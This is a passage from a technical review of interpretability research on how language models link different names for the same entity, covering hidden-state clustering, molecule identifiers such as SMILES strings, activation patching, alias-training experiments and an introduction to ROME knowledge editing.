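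In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used a model to describe its own hidden states. They saved the state at the last token of a name, then ran the model on a prompt that listed three other names, each followed by a short description, and ended with "x". They replaced the state of "x" with the saved one and let the model write the description. The table shows the results for "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023.

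| Layer of the saved state | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for queens and other female sovereigns |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last token at first represents only Wales, and the model incorporates the earlier words over six layers. "Lady Diana Spencer" ends in a surname, so the model would have to start from a different representation to identify the same person. The researchers did not test alternative names.

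In a comparison of the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, the descriptions of both groups became more like Wikipedia's over about the first five layers, but they were much worse for the unpopular entities. Perhaps a rare pseudonym for a famous person gives similarly poor results.

The method can overstate what a state contains, because the model keeps computing after the researchers insert the state. Even if the state represented only "Princess of Wales", the later layers might add "Diana".

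A similar experiment tested whether a model can get facts from the name's last token alone. The researchers took states from ordinary sentences that mentioned a subject and put them into prompts such as "The largest city in x". They used only facts that GPT-J (6B) could already state. On average across layers, the model gave the right currency for 51% of countries and the right chief executive for 48% of companies. States from early and middle layers generally gave better results than those from late layers.

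### The name and the entity are different things to recover

In "the *New York Times* reported", the last token of the name is probably "Times", and the model's internal state at that token does not necessarily contain the other words. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name they could recover from that state. They trained a vector that works like an instruction to write out the name, without changing the model.

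Phi-2, a small model from 2023, reproduced 64% of names in news text exactly from the state of their last token, and 93% when it also had the original sentence. Without the sentence, it reproduced 9% of random three-token sequences, so the model treats names differently from other strings. How often a name occurred in a large collection of training text affected accuracy more than its length in tokens.

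The scoring counts "New York City" as an error if the original text had "NYC". For consistent answers, that would be a good result, because the state would have identified the city under a different name. The researchers give only one such example, and it uses a very well-known nickname. When Phi-2 read "City of Lights", its state at layer 26 produced "Paris".

Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but facts about the entity harder to recover. The researchers trained a linear formula to turn a landmark's state into its country's state. It produced the right country for 74% of landmarks when given the last token's state, and did worse with the average.

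### Purity and inverse purity

Sakata and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's states for different names of one entity group together. They recorded the state at the last token of each entity mention in 164,516 sentences covering 7,877 entities. They then averaged the states for each entity to find its centre, and grouped the mentions into clusters by nearest centre.

Two measures compare an entity's cluster with its actual mentions:

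Purity = (mentions of the cluster's most common entity) / (all mentions in the cluster)

Inverse purity = (the entity's mentions in its own cluster) / (all the entity's mentions)

In an invented example, a model reads five mentions of David Guetta, two of which call him "Jack Back", and five mentions of the musician George Clanton.

| Mention | Nearest to Guetta's centre | Nearest to Clanton's centre |
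|---|---|---|
| "David Guetta" | 3 | 0 |
| "Jack Back" | 0 | 2 |
| "George Clanton" | 0 | 5 |

Guetta's cluster contains only mentions of Guetta, so its purity is 1. It has only three of the five mentions of him, so his inverse purity is 0.6. All five mentions of Clanton are in his cluster, so his inverse purity is 1, but the cluster also has two mentions of someone else, so its purity is 5/7, or 0.71. An alias in the wrong cluster lowers the inverse purity of its own entity and the purity of the cluster it was put in.

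The researchers combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

This gives 0.75 for Guetta and 0.83 for Clanton.

To check whether the score depends on how different an entity's names are, they used the variability score from the first section. For an entity with n names m₁ to mₙ, the formula is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ L(mᵢ, mⱼ) / max(|mᵢ|, |mⱼ|)

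Here L is the number of edits between two names and |m| is a name's length. For "The New York Times", "New York Times" and "NYT", the three pairs give 0.22, 0.83 and 0.79, so D, their mean, is 0.61.

### Names come together early and drift apart later

The researchers tested GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or earlier. For each layer, they plotted F1 against D and took the area under the curve. A model scores close to 1 if it groups an entity's mentions well even when the names are very different. They calculated a similar score for how well a model separates entities that share a name.

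| Layer | Llama-2 7B, different names | Llama-3 8B, different names | Llama-2 7B, ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 32 (last) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Llama-2 7B grouped different names for the same entity best at layers 7 and 8. At their best layers, the five models scored from 0.66 (GPT-2) to 0.84 (Llama-2 13B). FastText, an older method that represents a word the same way in every sentence, scored 0.61.

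In the last layers, the representations of different names for one entity moved apart again, while those of different entities with the same name stayed separate. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing the next word in the later layers interferes with identifying the entity. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports a similar pattern in LLaMA2 and BLOOM, where the states for the same fact in two languages became more alike up to the middle layers and less alike in the final ones.

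All five models did noticeably worse when D was above 0.8. For Saski Baskonia and its other name, "Taugrés", Llama-2 7B's F1 was 0.5.

Two features of the method probably make the models look better at linking names than they would be in a plain question.

The models read each name inside a sentence. The researchers entered every sentence twice and took each name's state from the second copy, so the state for "Taugrés" could draw on the whole sentence, including the words after the name. If those words were about Spanish basketball, they would bring the state closer to Saski Baskonia's centre even if the model had never linked the two names. The question "Where is Taugrés based?" provides almost no such context. Repeating the test with an invented name in the same sentences would show how much of the grouping comes from context.

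In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random numbers get a nearly perfect F1, partly because each mention shifts its entity's centre towards itself. The researchers therefore reduced each state to 20 numbers, a size at which random numbers score about 0.01. But the reduction method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to choose the combinations of the original numbers that best separate the entities. The scores therefore show that a state contains information about which entity a name refers to, but not that two names for the same entity are close together in the full state that the model uses.

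### Do closer states lead to more consistent answers?

Sakata and colleagues also had Llama-2 7B complete sentences about when organisations were founded and where their headquarters are. They used 20 organisations that each have similar names (D up to 0.3) and 20 that each have very different names (D of at least 0.7). For each organisation, they calculated the share of its names that produced the most common answer. This share averaged 71% for organisations with similar names and 39% for those with very different names.

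They interpret this as evidence that confused states cause inconsistent answers. However, they sorted the organisations by spelling rather than by how close the states were. Very different names may also be rarer or more ambiguous, and either could cause inconsistency regardless of how the states are grouped. The measure also doesn't account for whether the answers are right. Some of the disagreements were small, such as 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

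In another experiment, they replaced X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" with the state of a mention, and gave Llama-2 13B the right entity and a similar one as options. With states from early layers, it chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was somewhat higher for entities with better-separated states, but the correlation was only 0.18. Because many mentions resemble the entity's main name, the model could also answer some questions by matching the spelling.

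The closest study of correct answers is Liu and colleagues' work on 17 languages. They measured whether a model links two names by asking it to translate one into the other, for example from "フランス" to "France". They compared this with consistency, which is the share of facts the model got right in both languages out of those it got right in at least one. In all 12 models, language pairs with better translation of subject names also had higher consistency, with a correlation above 0.7. This may be partly because models were trained on more text in some languages, which would improve both translation and factual answers.

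Results for individual facts suggest that linking the names is necessary but far from sufficient. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. Gemma 3 12B could make at least one of these four translations for over 99% of facts, but it answered correctly in both languages for only 64%. The other 36% include facts that the model doesn't know in any language, and making one of the four translations is a weak test of whether it links the names.

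No published study seems to have tested whether a model keeps more of its correct answers when one name for an entity replaces another if its internal states for the two names are closer. Such a study would need to ask plain questions without helpful context. It would also need to compare pairs of names that are equally different in spelling and equally common in the training text, or the result could merely reflect that familiar names are easier.

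### Why close states are not enough

Two states can be close because the text that produced them is similar. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) illustrates this with 491 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each pair, one answer was right and the other wrong, but both ended with the same four words. Their final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means that the states point in the same direction. Likewise, "Kevin Kiermaier" and "Kevin James Kiermaier" end in the same surname, so their states may be close whether or not the model has learned that they refer to the same player.

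Instead of clustering, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. Sakata and colleagues trained one to predict the entity and got an F1 of about 0.9 in the best layers. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it.

*Slot Machines* (2026) describes a case where a model did not use some of the information in its states to answer a question. The researchers gave it a list of characters and their traits, such as "Chuck is tall", and asked which character had a certain trait. The states at one character's tokens also contained information about the previous character. Changing that information did not change the model's answer, but changing the states at the previous character's own tokens did.

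To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers therefore have to change the state and see what happens. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) does this by blending the states for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch translation, "hoofdstad van Canada":

blend = α × (Dutch state) + (1 − α) × (English state)

As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy generally moved from the model's accuracy in English to its accuracy in Dutch, without dropping sharply in between. The two states therefore seem to represent the fact in compatible ways. But "Canada" is the same word in both phrases, so this example is weak evidence about aliases. Patching between two names for the same molecule, which the next section covers, is a closer test.

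A model's internal state may identify the right entity too late for the model to look up the fact it needs. *Before the Word* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues of two-step questions, such as finding a company from its product and then finding its chief executive. It reports that models identified the unnamed entity in early layers and completed the second step in late ones. Copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, presumably because it gave the model more layers in which to look up the fact.

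Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a similar effect with 46 two-step questions. Vicuna 13B could do each step separately, but it answered only 20% of the combined questions correctly. Moving a hidden state to a different position and layer raised accuracy to 50%, although they counted a question as correct if any combination of layers produced the right answer.

An unfamiliar alias may create a two-step question of the same kind. The model has to link "Jack Back" to Guetta and then retrieve his occupation, "DJ". If it makes the link only in a middle layer, it may have too few layers left to retrieve the occupation. This would explain why a model can give the wrong answer even when it has stored both the link and the fact, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation on aliases.

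### Combining several names

If each name gives only part of the information about an entity, combining the states for several names might identify it better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *IRIS* to match records for the same entity in different databases. They tested it mainly with Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B.

For each record, the model reads the entity's name, properties and relations, and generates a full English name and a type, such as "person". It then reads the record again with each available name at the end, and the system saves the model's states for that name and type. The system leaves out names nearly identical to the original. The final representation gives half the weight to the original name and half to the average of the others. The system treats two records as a match if their representations point in nearly the same direction.

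The system ranked the right record first for 97.9% to 100% of entities on four benchmarks. On the benchmark with the biggest improvement, it scored 98.3%, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier method.

It is unclear how much of this comes from combining names. Removing the generated name and type lowered the scores by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, but this removed two things at once and kept any aliases already in the record. The system was not tested with only the original name. Most of the accuracy could come from the properties and relations, which often identify an entity without its name.

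The choice of layer made a bigger difference. On the same benchmark, Llama 3.1-8B scored 98.3% with states from layers 1 to 4, 84.2% with layers 12 to 14 and 96.0% with the last three layers. The high score for the early layers fits Sakata and colleagues' results, but the recovery in the last layers doesn't. The prompts may explain this discrepancy, since *IRIS* puts the whole record before the name and asks about the entity's "core semantics".

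The benchmarks only test whether records match, so they don't show whether combining names would improve factual answers. Researchers could test this by averaging the states for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back", inserting the result into a question about his occupation, and comparing the answer with the one for "Jack Back" alone. Morand and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that this would help, because averaging the tokens within a name made the name easier to recover but facts about the entity harder.

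## Recognising a molecule without reaching the facts about it

Most of the studies so far measured either a model's answers under different names or its hidden states. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) measured both on the same molecules and also tested whether the models could tell which molecule a name referred to. Together, these measurements can separate a link that a model never learned from one that it learned but did not use.

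### Three names for aspirin

Their benchmark, ChemIDBench, has three names for each molecule. For aspirin they are:

- the common name, "aspirin";
- the IUPAC name, "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid", which follows the naming rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry;
- the SMILES string, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.

In SMILES, a letter stands for an atom, "=" for a double bond, and round brackets enclose a side branch. Matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring, and lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, so "c1ccccc1" represents a benzene ring of six carbon atoms.

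Saadi and Wang started from 3,025 molecules with approved medical uses in ChEMBL, a database of drugs and similar compounds. They removed salts, mixtures, duplicates and molecules whose uses they could not grade, which left 896. For each name of each molecule, they then asked the models seven questions, such as what condition the molecule treats and whether it contains a benzene ring. The models had to reply with the answer alone, in at most 40 tokens.

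The seven models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B and ChemDFM-v1.5-8B specialise in chemistry. The other five are general models from 2024: Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, Qwen2-72B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Different names help with different questions

| Model | Use, common name | Use, SMILES | Use, IUPAC | Benzene ring, common name | Benzene ring, SMILES | Benzene ring, IUPAC |
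|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 76.7% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 58.6% | 86.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 65.5% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 71.0% | 84.3% | 88.6% |

All seven models identified what a drug treats far better from its common name than from its SMILES string, but they detected a benzene ring better from the SMILES string. Retention for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B on medical uses can be calculated from the published counts.

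| | Right by SMILES | Wrong by SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| Right by common name | 15 | 333 |
| Wrong by common name | 4 | 544 |

The model kept 15 of its 348 right answers, or 4.3%. The seven models each kept between 1.5% and 9.4% of theirs. Pythia-12B, by comparison, kept 60% to 80% of its right answers when Wikipedia aliases replaced the canonical names.

Saadi and Wang conclude that the name determines which knowledge a model can reach. That fits the question about medical uses, but the benzene question is partly a different task, because a model can find the ring by reading the SMILES string, whereas with "aspirin" it has to recall the structure. Molecular formulas are harder to read off, because SMILES omits most hydrogen atoms and the model has to count the rest. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B still did much better on formulas with SMILES, but all five general models did best with the common name. Qwen2-72B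 got 16.7% of formulas right by common name and 2.9% by SMILES.

The scores for medical uses are low even with common names, partly because of strict grading. An answer had to contain one of ChEMBL's terms for the condition, and the researchers had discarded terms that applied to more than 2% of the molecules. The strict grading lowers the scores under all three names, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

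Drug name endings could explain some of the lost answers. The common names are mostly generic drug names, and SMILES strings lack the clue in endings such as "-cillin", which Mo and colleagues studied. Repeating the test with brand names would show how many of those answers were guesses based on the ending.

### Naming a molecule and still missing its use

A model that cannot identify a molecule from its SMILES string is unlikely to answer correctly when asked what the molecule treats. Saadi and Wang therefore separately analysed the molecules that each model could name from SMILES alone.

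ChemDFM-v2.0-14B named 62 molecules from their SMILES. It gave the right use for 25 of them (40.3%) when asked by common name, but for only 2 (3.2%) when asked by SMILES. So for at least 23 molecules, it could give the name from the SMILES and the use from the name, but not the use from the SMILES. Saadi and Wang call this a "cross-identifier binding failure".

Those 23 cases show that the failure occurs, but they account for only a small part of the gap. About 93% of the uses ChemDFM-v2.0-14B got right by common name belonged to molecules it could not name from SMILES. Not connecting the SMILES string to the name is still enough to explain most of the lost answers.

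The other models add little to this test. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B named 72 molecules, and gave the use of 14 when asked by common name and 6 when asked by SMILES. If all 6 were among the 14, it answered 8 molecules only by common name and none only by SMILES, which is a statistically significant difference. If none were, the split is 14 to 6, which is not significant. No general model named more than seven molecules.

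An easier test gave the models a SMILES string and two names to choose from. The wrong name belonged to a similar molecule in one round, a random molecule in another and a molecule of very different size in the third. A molecule counted as recognised if the model chose correctly all three times. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B recognised 576 molecules by this standard, and gave the right use for 42.7% of them by common name and 4.0% by SMILES. (These results imply a SMILES score of 3.6% over all 896 molecules, slightly above the 2.1% in the main results.)

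Passing this test is weaker evidence that a model has learned the link. Guessing would succeed three times in a row for one molecule in eight on average, or 112 of the 896. Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 240, so it probably got many of those right by luck. A model can also choose correctly without identifying the molecule, for example by matching "chlor" in a name to "Cl", the symbol for chlorine, in the string.

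The presence of a SMILES string in the question does little to disrupt a model's recall. When the researchers kept the string and added the common name, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's accuracy on medical uses rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, almost as high as with the common name alone. Across the six models in this test, adding the name closed 92% to 99% of the accuracy gap between using only the SMILES string and using only the common name.

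### When the two names disagree

Saadi and Wang also wrote self-contradictory prompts that paired the SMILES string of one drug with the statement that the molecule "is known as" another. They then asked about the molecule's name, use or structure, one question at a time.

ChemDFM-v2.0-14B gave the false name in 85.5% of cases and the true one in 1.0%. It gave a correct use for the drug the false name belongs to in 32.3% of cases, close to the 38.6% it scored when given that name alone. But its answers about benzene rings were right for the SMILES string in 95.3% of cases. The other models followed the same pattern.

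The results are hard to explain if the model combines both names into a single representation of the molecule and answers every question from it. They are weaker evidence for two separate routes to stored knowledge, because the prompt had just stated what the molecule was known as, which made repeating the false name a reasonable response, and the benzene ring was visible in the string.

The researchers also asked directly whether a name was correct for a structure. To allow for models that tend to say yes or no whatever the question, they used a measure from signal detection theory:

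d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the share of wrong names the model rejects, and F is the share of right names it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell right names from wrong ones.

ChemDFM-v1.5-8B rejected 43.1% of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules, and ChemDFM-v2.0-14B rejected 36.9%. But the smaller model also rejected 34.5% of the right names, compared with 6.4% for the larger one. The smaller model's d′ was therefore 0.22, compared with 1.19 for the larger model. By the same formula, Pythia-12B's yes-or-no answers about Wikipedia aliases have a d′ of about 0.1.

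ChemDFM-v2.0-14B rejected 84.3% of wrong names that belonged to molecules of very different size. It could evidently use rough features of a structure to check a name, but it often accepted the name of a similar drug.

### Copying a hidden state from one name to the other

Activation patching can test whether the state produced by the common name is enough to bring back the missing answer. One run of the model read a sentence such as "The molecule commonly known as 'aspirin' is primarily used to treat". Another read the same sentence with the SMILES string. At one layer at a time, Saadi and Wang copied the state of the last token from the first run into the second and measured how likely the right condition became:

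Recovery = (L_patched − L_SMILES) / (L_name − L_SMILES)

L is the average log-probability per token of the right answer. Suppose L is −1.0 with the common name and −3.0 with SMILES, and copying the state raises the SMILES value to −1.2. Recovery is then 1.8/2.0, or 90%.

At the best layer for each model, average recovery ranged from 76.4% for ChemDFM-v1.5-8B to 138.4% for Qwen2-72B. These layers were between halfway and about five-sixths of the way through the model. As a control, the researchers copied the state from a drug with a different use. This made the right answer less likely than it was without patching, with average recoveries from −30.9% to −208.2%.

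These results show that the later layers can produce the answer after the model reads SMILES, and that copying a state from just any drug name is not enough.

However, they don't show where the SMILES run goes wrong. By the middle layers, a model may already have moved facts about the subject to the last token. The copied state could then contain "pain" instead of anything that identifies aspirin. The control doesn't rule this out, because a state that contains another drug's use would also make the right answer less likely. A better control would use a drug with the same use, such as ibuprofen. If ibuprofen's state helped the aspirin prompt as much as aspirin's own, the copied states would probably represent the use more than the molecule. Another option is to copy an early state from the end of the common name to the end of the SMILES string, before the model has read the words about treatment.

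Recoveries above 100% also warrant caution, because a few molecules with small gaps can raise the average considerably. The researchers kept only molecules with a gap of at least 0.2 between the two names (491 of the 896 for Qwen2-72B), calculated a percentage for each, and averaged the percentages. A molecule with a gap of 0.2 and an improvement of 0.6 therefore counts as 300%. Choosing the best layer raises the average further.

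### Matching states across names

Saadi and Wang next tested whether a model's hidden states for two names of one molecule are similar. For six of the models, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a short prompt containing the name. They then searched the 896 SMILES prompts for the average most similar to that of a given name. A random choice would be right 0.11% of the time.

| Model | Common name to SMILES | IUPAC name to SMILES |
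|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 0.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Each chemistry model is followed by the general model the researchers compared it with. The chemistry models were much better than the general models at matching IUPAC names to SMILES, but little or no better with common names. Training on chemistry seems to have connected two descriptions of a structure without connecting either to the common name, which the model can use to state what the drug is for.

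The low scores for common names don't prove that the link is missing. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B named 6.9% of the molecules from SMILES but matched only 0.8% by their states, so matching by states misses links that the model can use. One reason may be the averaging, which hid facts in Morand and colleagues' experiments too. Here the averages also include the words around the name.

The IUPAC scores may overstate how well the models identify molecules. A large molecule usually has both a long IUPAC name and a long SMILES string, and an unusual element is visible in both. Similar states could partly reflect shared length or unusual elements.

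### Proteins with uninformative codes

SMILES is an unusual alias because it describes the molecule it names. To check whether that explains the results, Saadi and Wang repeated parts of the study with human proteins. They compared gene symbols such as "TP53" with codes from the protein database UniProt, such as "P04637", which do not describe the protein's structure. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B answered questions on 16,388 proteins, and four smaller or general models answered questions on 1,000.

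All five models scored 0.0% at identifying proteins from their codes. When given a protein's code and asked where in the cell it is found, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B was right 23.9% of the time, less than the 27.3% it would have scored by always answering "cytoplasm". In the four models that handled gene symbols well, adding the symbol to the code raised accuracy to the level reached with the symbol alone.

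This confirms that a model can fail to reach a fact even when the alias contains no difficult notation. But it does not replicate the most important result, the 23 molecules that ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could name and describe. If a model cannot identify any protein from its code, the simplest explanation is that it never learned what the codes refer to.

Patching in the protein test recovered 88% to 110% of the gap on average. The best layers to patch were later than for molecules, and almost at the end in two models. A state copied that late probably contains the answer itself, so Saadi and Wang claim only that the copied state is enough to improve the answer, not that the protein test shows where the failure occurs.

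### Agreement between SMILES and IUPAC names

Earlier work found even less agreement between two notations. *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan, Chen and Cho, 2025) tested whether models could predict the products of 300 chemical reactions from starting molecules written in SMILES or as IUPAC names. For general models from GPT-4 to o3-mini, the two predictions agreed at most 1% of the time after a correction for chance.

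The scoring made agreement very hard to achieve. The researchers compared two predictions in the same notation, so for one of them the model always had to read one notation and write the other. In a separate translation test, o3-mini did this correctly for only 0.3% of molecules. Exact-match scoring also counts a valid but non-standard IUPAC name as a disagreement.

Yan and colleagues' correction for chance can be misleading too. They trained a small GPT-2 model to predict whether molecules act against HIV, and its answers for the two notations agreed 97.3% of the time. Since nearly all the molecules are inactive, the agreement expected by chance was 91.1%. They subtracted this from the observed agreement and reported 6.2%, but perfect agreement would have scored only 8.9%. Cohen's kappa, which divides the difference by this maximum, is about 0.70.

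They also trained GPT-2, Mistral 7B and CodeT5 with a penalty for assigning different answer probabilities when the notation changed. The models' predictions about reactions became more consistent but hardly more accurate. In one analysis, 46 of the 300 reactions went from inconsistent to consistent, and for many of the harder ones the model now gave the same wrong product for both notations. BERT showed a similar problem when Elazar and colleagues trained it only to make its answers match.

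A broader comparison suggests that no single notation is best for every task. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on eight tasks with nine notations. For matching a molecule to a written description, IUPAC names were best or tied for best in all 16 models. The descriptions often contain parts of systematic names, so some of this advantage may come from matching words. For telling apart molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, formats that list every atom and bond were usually better.

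Training on one notation did not reliably improve the others. With SMILES, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B matched 72% of molecules to their descriptions, compared with 27% for Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was built on. But it was worse than Qwen2.5-14B at counting atoms from IUPAC names and from InChI, another standard notation. This agrees with evidence from ChemIDBench that chemistry training can improve one way of reaching an answer and leave others weak.

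### What reasoning models might change

ChemIDBench required immediate answers, which may be the main limit on how far its results apply to current models. A reasoning model can write out a molecule's name before answering and then read it, so the step from SMILES to name would no longer be hidden.

Reasoning models have already improved at converting between notations. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) gave models 100 SMILES strings and asked for their IUPAC names. They accepted any name that a program could convert back to the right structure. GPT-4o got none right. The reasoning model o3-mini got 10% to 29%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35% to 44% in its highest reasoning modes. In one published excerpt, o3-mini switched between SMILES, IUPAC names and structural formulas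 as it worked, although the question contained only SMILES.

The models could still be sensitive to how a SMILES string is written. A molecule can have several valid strings, depending on where the writer starts. Ethanol is usually "CCO" but can also be "OCC". When the researchers reordered the strings, o3-mini's accuracy at counting the bonds between two points in a molecule fell by about 40%. Some of that drop may have come from losing a shortcut, because the standard strings always began at one of the two points. o3-mini's accuracy at writing IUPAC names stayed about the same.

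In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026), GPT-5 converted 92.3% of SMILES strings correctly into MolJSON, a new format that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds. It converted only 43.5% into IUPAC names. GPT-5 could therefore read most of the structures, and its main difficulty was writing the names.

Better conversion to IUPAC names would not be enough to fix the failures in ChemIDBench, because models identified medical uses nearly as poorly from IUPAC names as from SMILES. Qwen2-72B, the best model with IUPAC names, gave the right use for only 9.5% of molecules. A reasoning model would probably need to get from the structure to the common name, such as "aspirin", which it must have learned because no rule produces it. Saadi and Wang tried a simple version of this by inserting ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's own guess at the common name into the question.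 The model guessed the name correctly for only 7.1% of the molecules, and its accuracy on medical uses reached only 4.9%.

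## Teaching or editing a fact under one name and testing another

Tests of finished models can't show where an answer came from. If a model says that Jack Back is a DJ, its training text may have stated that fact about "Jack Back", or the model may have carried it over from "David Guetta". The name counts from RedirectQA could not distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can test whether a model connects two names for the same thing by controlling what it learns under each. They can teach it a new alias for someone who already appears in its training data, then use the alias to ask for facts it could only have learned under the old name. They can also change a fact under one familiar name and check whether the answer changes under another.

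### New aliases for famous people

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave Pythia-2.8B random strings as aliases for famous people. The strings had not appeared in the model's earlier training text, and their letters gave no clue to the person.

The data covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each. The further training used two kinds of text:

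- definitions, which consist of a random tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra";
- questions and answers that use only the alias, such as what xyz did ("Queen").

The model then had to answer other questions about the same aliases. No passage contained both a definition and a question, so the model had to rely on its weights to connect them.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases with a true definition than about aliases with none. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and repeated the experiment 20 times, so the definitions must have caused the difference. This is direct evidence that learning a link between two names can help a model use facts it learned under one name to answer questions about the other.

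The definitions could not have helped much, though, because the model did almost as well on aliases as on ordinary names without them. It had seen answers to other questions about each alias, and someone's birthplace and dates can narrow down who they are or what they did.

In a second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. All of these definitions were true, but some began with a tag that had always marked true definitions in the first stage, and others began with a tag that had always marked false ones. The model did slightly better on aliases introduced by the reliable tag, so how well it learned an alias depended partly on signs of a trustworthy source.

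The researchers also asked directly for the name of xyz. Accuracy was lower than on the factual questions. Pythia-12B was similarly poor at recognizing Wikipedia aliases, though it could often state the facts associated with them. But some of the factual questions, such as those about gender or occupation, have few likely answers and are easier to guess than a name.

### The order of the names matters

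When the alias came after the name in the definition, as in "Cleopatra xyz", the model did very poorly at identifying the person the alias referred to. This fits the "reversal curse" that Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

This probably happens because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on "Cleopatra xyz" teaches it to produce "xyz" after "Cleopatra", but a question about xyz requires it to produce "Cleopatra" after "xyz".

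If ordinary training works the same way, a model learns little about who Jack Back is from "David Guetta also records as Jack Back" and more from "Jack Back is David Guetta". Reference works usually put the main name first, which could be one reason models answer so many questions correctly under the main name but not under an alias. The effect may be weaker in practice, since large text collections probably contain many pairs of names in both orders. Larger Pythia models also did better in these experiments, and all of them are small by current standards.

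### Invented people and varied wording

Researchers can control both the facts and the names by teaching a model about invented people. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic biographies. When each biography was worded only one way, a model could memorise the text and still fail to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. Including several wordings of each biography largely fixed this. Repeating the person's full name in place of pronouns also helped.

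Each invented person had only one name, so these results apply to aliases only by analogy. They suggest that a model can store a fact but retrieve it only in a particular context. An alias that appears in one or two fixed phrases may have the same problem. A direct test would give each invented person two names, state some facts under each, and vary how often a passage connects the names.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training an already trained model on new people quickly damaged its recall of the earlier ones. The damage came in the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned very little about the new people. Mixing in text about the earlier people reduced the damage. A wrong answer under a new alias could therefore come from general damage to recall, so researchers should also test people whom the new training did not mention.

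### Facts learned in another language

Two other recent studies control the language in which a model learns a fact. These are also analogous to studies of aliases, rather than direct tests, because changing the language changes every word of the question and not just the name.

*Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, after training on invented facts in English, answered 97% of questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Facts transferred more easily between similar languages. Some of the gap may come from the model's weaker grasp of Zulu, which would lower its score even if it linked the names perfectly.

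In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed chosen facts from Persian text before using it to train a model that had learned those facts in English. Under the strictest removal, a large majority of the facts did not carry over to Persian.

Two of their findings also matter for experiments on aliases. Removing only the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer left enough other evidence for the model to learn the fact in Persian. To keep a model from learning a fact under an alias, an experimenter would therefore have to remove more than direct statements of the fact. Wrong options that were easy to rule out also made transfer look much better than it was, because the model could choose the right answer from loose associations.

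### How ROME edits a fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to alter its output about one chosen fact. For example, a researcher might edit a model to output that David Guetta is a boxer, then test it with his alias, Jack Back. This reverses the experiment with random aliases, since the fact is new and the names are old.

ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits a fact at the point where the model processes the subject's name. Each layer has a feed-forward component, which revises each token's state separately. Part of this component is a table of weights, W, that turns one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value.

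1. It records the key at the last token of the subject's name, k\*, in a chosen layer.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer.
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

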